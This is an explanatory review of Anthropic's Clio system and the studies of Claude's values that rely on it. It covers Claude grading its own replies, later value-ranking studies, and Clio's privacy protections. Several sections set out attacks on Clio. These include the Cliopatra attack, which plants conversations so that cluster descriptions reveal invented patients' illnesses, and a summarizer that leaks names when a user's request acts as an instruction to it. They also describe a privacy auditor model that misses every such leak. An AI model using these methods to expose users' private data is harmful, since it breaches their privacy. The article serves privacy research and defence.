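Claude judged its own replies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inclined to find helpfulness, which its training emphasizes. They argue that Claude may also be better at recognizing the principles behind its answers, and that they tried to limit bias with careful prompts and human checks. Judgments by a model from another company would have been a useful comparison. This bias matters less when comparing tasks, as long as it inflates "helpfulness" about equally in each.

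It is also unclear whether "helpfulness" is a value or just a description of what an assistant does. In a WildChat conversation used as a test, a user wanted shorter titles for products such as artificial cakes. The method found that the AI expressed "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". With a stricter prompt that counted only explicitly stated values, it found none. On the Claude data, the stricter prompt reduced "helpfulness" from 23.4% of conversations to 2.5%, and "professionalism" from 22.9% to 0.9%. The researchers considered leaving out such basic service values, but kept them because they make up so much of what Claude expresses.

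A similar problem arises when Claude writes on someone's behalf. If a user asks for a prayer, the method may record "religious devotion". That value shapes the text, but Huang and colleagues doubt that it shows what Claude itself holds, if Claude can hold values at all. They argue that writing the prayer still implies some acceptance, since Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with. They also found that the method too often recorded "strong support" when Claude wrote persuasive text, so the 28.2% figure is probably too high.

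Huang and colleagues think Claude's priorities are clearest when it resists. Claude explicitly stated a value in 91.4% of conversations where it strongly resisted the user, compared with 59.2% of those where it strongly supported them. Anthropic's post about the study, *Values in the wild*, suggests that resistance may reveal Claude's deepest values. A simpler explanation is that Claude usually gives reasons when it refuses, so it would mention ethics more often in refusals whatever was driving its behaviour. The researchers accept that conversations alone can't fully determine a model's underlying values.

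The method also needs many real conversations, so it can't test a model before release. The researchers present it as a complement to pre-release tests, and Anthropic adds that the method could catch problems that appear only in real use.

### Studies that reused the list of values

Anthropic published the 3,307 values, their groupings and their frequencies, but not the conversations. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and part of the list to classify the arguments models made in moral debates. The paper cautions that the list came from one family of models working as chat assistants.

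In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that each made two of the values conflict. One was about whether an internet provider should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer prices, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

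Across twelve models from four companies, at least two differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests. Where models disagreed most, Claude models favoured "ethical responsibility" more than other companies' models did, and OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Zhang and colleagues note that the list leans toward values Claude expresses, and that Claude models did most of the judging.

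Tim, in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used 43,960 of these requests to test whether a model's past choices between values predict its later ones. For each model, the analysis gave every value a strength, θ, using a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. If a request doesn't favour either value, the probability that the model puts value A ahead of value B is

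1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" had a strength of −0.02, which implies it would favour drama about 85% of the time. The gap was much wider for xAI's Grok-4, implying a probability of over 99.9%.

On requests that Tim held back for testing, the rankings predicted the preferred value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would score 50%. The rankings were less useful for predicting refusals. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favoured values generally didn't make it more willing to help. So the labels capture consistent preferences in some models, but a ranking of values may reveal little about the limits a model learned in training.

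### Newer Claude models

The original study covers Claude 3 and 3.5 models and compares them with 3.7 Sonnet, so its percentages don't describe newer versions. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It used 309,815 subjective conversations that Anthropic collected over two weeks in May 2026, according to the news site The Decoder.

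The researchers first merged the 3,307 values into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation, and the researchers used a statistical method to find which values tended to occur together. This produced four scales, which run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution (getting the task done). The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's values, which makes the comparison between models fairer than the 2025 comparison.

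Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution by 0.24 standard deviations, and Sonnet 4.6 toward deference by 0.14. These differences are small. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. The scores also varied by language, with Claude warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people asking about the same business plan in different languages might therefore come away with different impressions of it. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences between languages or how many of them are desirable.

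The four scales account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Anthropic argues that they track something real because they match how staff and users describe the models, such as Sonnet 4.6's reputation for warmth. But Claude again assigned the labels, which could reflect the same features of tone that give people those impressions. The study's methods also differed from those of the first. It sampled the three models and 20 languages equally, regardless of their share of real use, and it used a fixed list of values, so it couldn't discover values that the older models had never expressed.

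## Whether Clio protects users' privacy

All these studies depend on Clio turning private conversations into descriptions that don't identify anyone. Anthropic's tests found no private information in those descriptions, and outside auditors couldn't identify any users from them. But other researchers planted conversations in a copy of Clio and got it to reveal the illnesses of invented patients.

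### Four layers of protection

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. They describe four layers of protection in Clio. Two are the ban on names in summaries and the minimum cluster size. The third is an instruction to the model that describes each cluster to omit private information. Clio then removes any description that the privacy auditor rates 1 or 2 out of 5.

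The auditor's prompt includes sample ratings. A request for help applying to a seafood restaurant in a named town gets a 2 because it could point to a particular business. A conversation about severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because the auditor is meant to judge whether a description could identify someone, regardless of how sensitive the subject is.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers by having the auditor rate the raw conversations, the summaries, and the cluster descriptions. It rated about 10% of the conversations as private, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions scored 5, and a few scored 4.

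The size of this test is unclear. Tamkin and colleagues give the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as they assume in their cost estimate, the test covered 50 or 250 descriptions. Even with no private descriptions found, the true rate could be as high as about 6% if there were 50, or about 1% if there were 250.

The result also depends on the auditor model, which classified 98% of 1,237 curated examples correctly. To make the private examples, the researchers inserted fictional details such as names, addresses and financial information into harmless cluster descriptions. This is a good test of whether the auditor notices obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that it would notice several ordinary facts that together identify someone.

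Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* that Anthropic's published prompt for describing clusters never tells the model to omit private information. Anthropic may have put such an instruction in the prompt's space for extra requirements, but the one example of these requirements it published concerns only how to phrase the cluster's name.

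### Safety runs and consent

Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster size and the privacy auditor when it uses Clio to look for abuse, so that a small number of authorized staff can find the accounts responsible. Its claims about anonymity therefore apply only to research runs.

Anthropic tells users about both kinds of run on a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* The page mentions no way to opt out of either.

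Users do have a choice about training. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train models on people's chats unless they opt out. Previously they had to opt in, as Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Under the new terms, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. New versions of its privacy policy took effect in January and July 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas.

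It isn't clear whether people who refuse to let Anthropic train on their chats also keep those chats out of Clio. For the 2026 outside studies, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions only from users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such limit for the Claude.ai conversations.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) argues that companies should let people opt out of this kind of analysis. Mehta worries that people may avoid asking for help with subjects such as domestic violence or immigration if they think their questions could appear in published results, even anonymously. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive. Their main response is to be open about how Clio works. This helps people decide whether to use Claude, but it doesn't give them a way to use Claude without being included in the analysis.

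Tamkin and colleagues also raise the problem of group privacy, where statistics reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member. Under Anthropic's 2026 privacy rules, this is a harm only when the group is small and identifiable, such as one local religious congregation. For larger groups, Anthropic considers the question when it reviews each study's design.

### A mathematical guarantee and its cost

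Clio's protections rest on tests, which can miss things. Differential privacy instead offers a mathematical guarantee that one record can change the published results only slightly. Suppose x and x′ are two samples that differ by a single conversation, and M is the system that turns a sample into published text. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

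A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 1, and a description mentioning a rare illness has a 1% chance of appearing without a certain patient's chat in the sample. Adding the chat can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, so the description reveals little about whether the chat was in the sample.

Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise to numbers. Tamkin and colleagues considered this difficult for Clio because it publishes detailed text, and there is no equally simple way to add noise to a sentence.

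*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a system that avoids this problem. The system, also called Urania, groups conversations with a noisy version of k-means and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model then writes each cluster's description from the top keywords alone. Because that model never sees the conversations or their summaries, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on how well any model follows instructions.

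Stricter privacy settings make the descriptions much less informative. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics that the Clio version found. At the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

Even the strictest setting was fairly loose. The ε values of its steps add up to 5, so one conversation could make an output up to about 148 times as likely. The guarantee applies per conversation, so it is weaker for someone with many chats in the sample.

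When models judged the descriptions, they preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time. But both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average, and Clio's approach looks better in the examples. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio version put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more than the models did.

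### Missed names and leaked details

Other researchers have looked for weaknesses in single layers. Pham and colleagues tested Clio's summarizer on real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. One was Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put these names into short texts that a user wanted Claude to paraphrase.

On average, 3.9% of the summaries included the name. When the user asked for the name to stay unchanged, the rate rose to 18.2%, apparently because the summarizer treated the user's request as an instruction to itself. For common names, the rate was 7.6% with or without the request, mostly because of names like Austin and Virginia that are also places. The auditor was more lenient when a summary leaked an unusual name.

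Analysts don't see these summaries. A name would reach analysts only if the model describing the cluster repeated it and the auditor missed it. Pham and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. They also object that the summarizer protects people unequally, since someone with an unusual name may be more likely to have it exposed.

Mehta's CanaryBench tests cluster summaries in general and didn't use Clio. Mehta planted recognizable strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted conversations directly, planted strings leaked in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. With a minimum cluster size of 25 and a filter that removed such strings, none leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

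This is a strong argument against quoting users, but Clio isn't prompted to do that. It is weaker evidence about the defences, because Mehta designed the filter to recognize the planted strings and tested it only in combination with the minimum size. Real identifying details can be harder to recognize, as when someone describes their job and town without giving a name.

### The Cliopatra attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes an attack on all of Clio's privacy layers together. An outsider who knows a few facts about a person, such as their age, gender and one symptom, wants to learn what illness they have. The attacker plants conversations so that Clio groups them with the person's real chat and the cluster description reveals the illness. The minimum cluster size offers little protection, because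 Clio can't detect whether many accounts belong to the same attacker.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. For ethical reasons, they invented 100 patients and had Claude write a realistic chat for each. They mixed each chat with 1,000 WildChat conversations and gave the attacker a list of possible diseases. Even before the attack, Claude's summaries revealed the disease in 49% of the patients' chats.

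The paper's headline result is that the attack can extract medical histories from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision. This result comes from a version of Clio that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The attacker answered only when a cluster description seemed to reveal the illness, which happened for 65% of the patients, and 98.4% of those answers were correct.

Clio was harder to attack when it ran on Claude models, as the real system does. An attacker who always gave an answer was right for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone. An attacker who answered only when confident answered for 17% of patients and was right every time. With so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%.

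The next table shows how often the confident attacker gave an answer. In the last three rows the attacker knew more about each patient, but success fell sharply as the number of chats grew.

| Models running Clio | WildChat conversations | Symptoms known | Patients for whom the attacker answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
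| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

In larger samples, Clio was less likely to put the planted conversations in the same cluster as the patient's. All the answers in the last row were correct, but 2% is only two patients, and guessing from five symptoms was right 53% of the time. Anthropic's published studies typically use at least 250,000 conversations, so the success rate there could be even lower. Annamalai and colleagues respond that a privacy system should protect everyone, including the few people whose chats are easiest to expose.

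Their result for the privacy auditor is more damaging. Across the different versions of Clio, they gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted an illness. It flagged none of them and gave more than half a 5, the safest rating. Its reasoning was that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age, gender and symptoms were general information. That is a reasonable reading of its instructions, but someone who already knows a person's age, gender and symptoms can use them to recognize that person. Using a more capable model as the auditor didn't help.

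Adding noise helped more. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania that used Claude models, the share of confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%. They had set ε to 25, which is far too high to guarantee meaningful privacy, so the improvement came from the noise itself.

Kairouz works at Google, which competes with Anthropic, and also co-wrote the Urania and missed-names papers, so the three papers aren't independent of one another. But Anthropic published Clio's prompts, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that similar systems at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft are vulnerable in principle, though they didn't test them.

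### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it published a threat model describing the attacks it thinks Clio must withstand. Anthropic assumes a capable attacker who knows how Clio works, has all the published data and can use any public information and the best AI models. An attack counts as successful if it identifies a person, reveals a sensitive fact about them, or narrows a sensitive cluster to a few real people.

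Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical. The attacker wouldn't know what question a study was meant to answer, and Anthropic reveals the sampling dates only afterwards. Enough planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled, form a cluster and get past both automated checks and human reviewers.

Random sampling is a serious obstacle for an attacker, but the Cliopatra experiments always included the patient's chat in the sample. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, for example, the patient's chat would be missing 99.9% of the time. The attacker would also need to plant about 1,000 times as many conversations to get the same number into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attack might take millions of conversations, but they cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious users already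 operate on that scale.

The value of human review is less certain. Annamalai and colleagues designed a version of the attack whose descriptions look like ordinary requests, and it worked against Claude about as often as the original did. But they didn't show the descriptions to human reviewers, so nobody knows how many would pass review.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from privacy researchers at Imperial College London. It gave them the threat model, the clusters from the three outside studies, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify users. According to Anthropic, they identified nobody and found no violation of the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software.

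Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording. A higher minimum would also force an attacker to plant more conversations, but it wouldn't stop one with enough accounts.

The audit is good evidence that the published clusters don't readily identify anyone, but little evidence that Clio can resist the Cliopatra attack, because the auditors received finished clusters and could not plant conversations beforehand. Annamalai and colleagues make this objection and add that giving more researchers access means more people have the motive and knowledge to attempt an attack.

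Anthropic considered that a malicious researcher might design a harmful study, but not that one might plant conversations. It treated planted conversations as the work of an outsider who knows neither the question nor the dates. A researcher, or an acquaintance of one, would know the question and might be able to guess the dates. That would remove one of the obstacles Anthropic relies on, though the planted conversations would still have to be selected in the random sample.

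Anthropic could settle much of this dispute by letting auditors add conversations about invented patients to Claude's live traffic before a study, then checking whether any of their illnesses appear in the results. Neither side has reported such a test.
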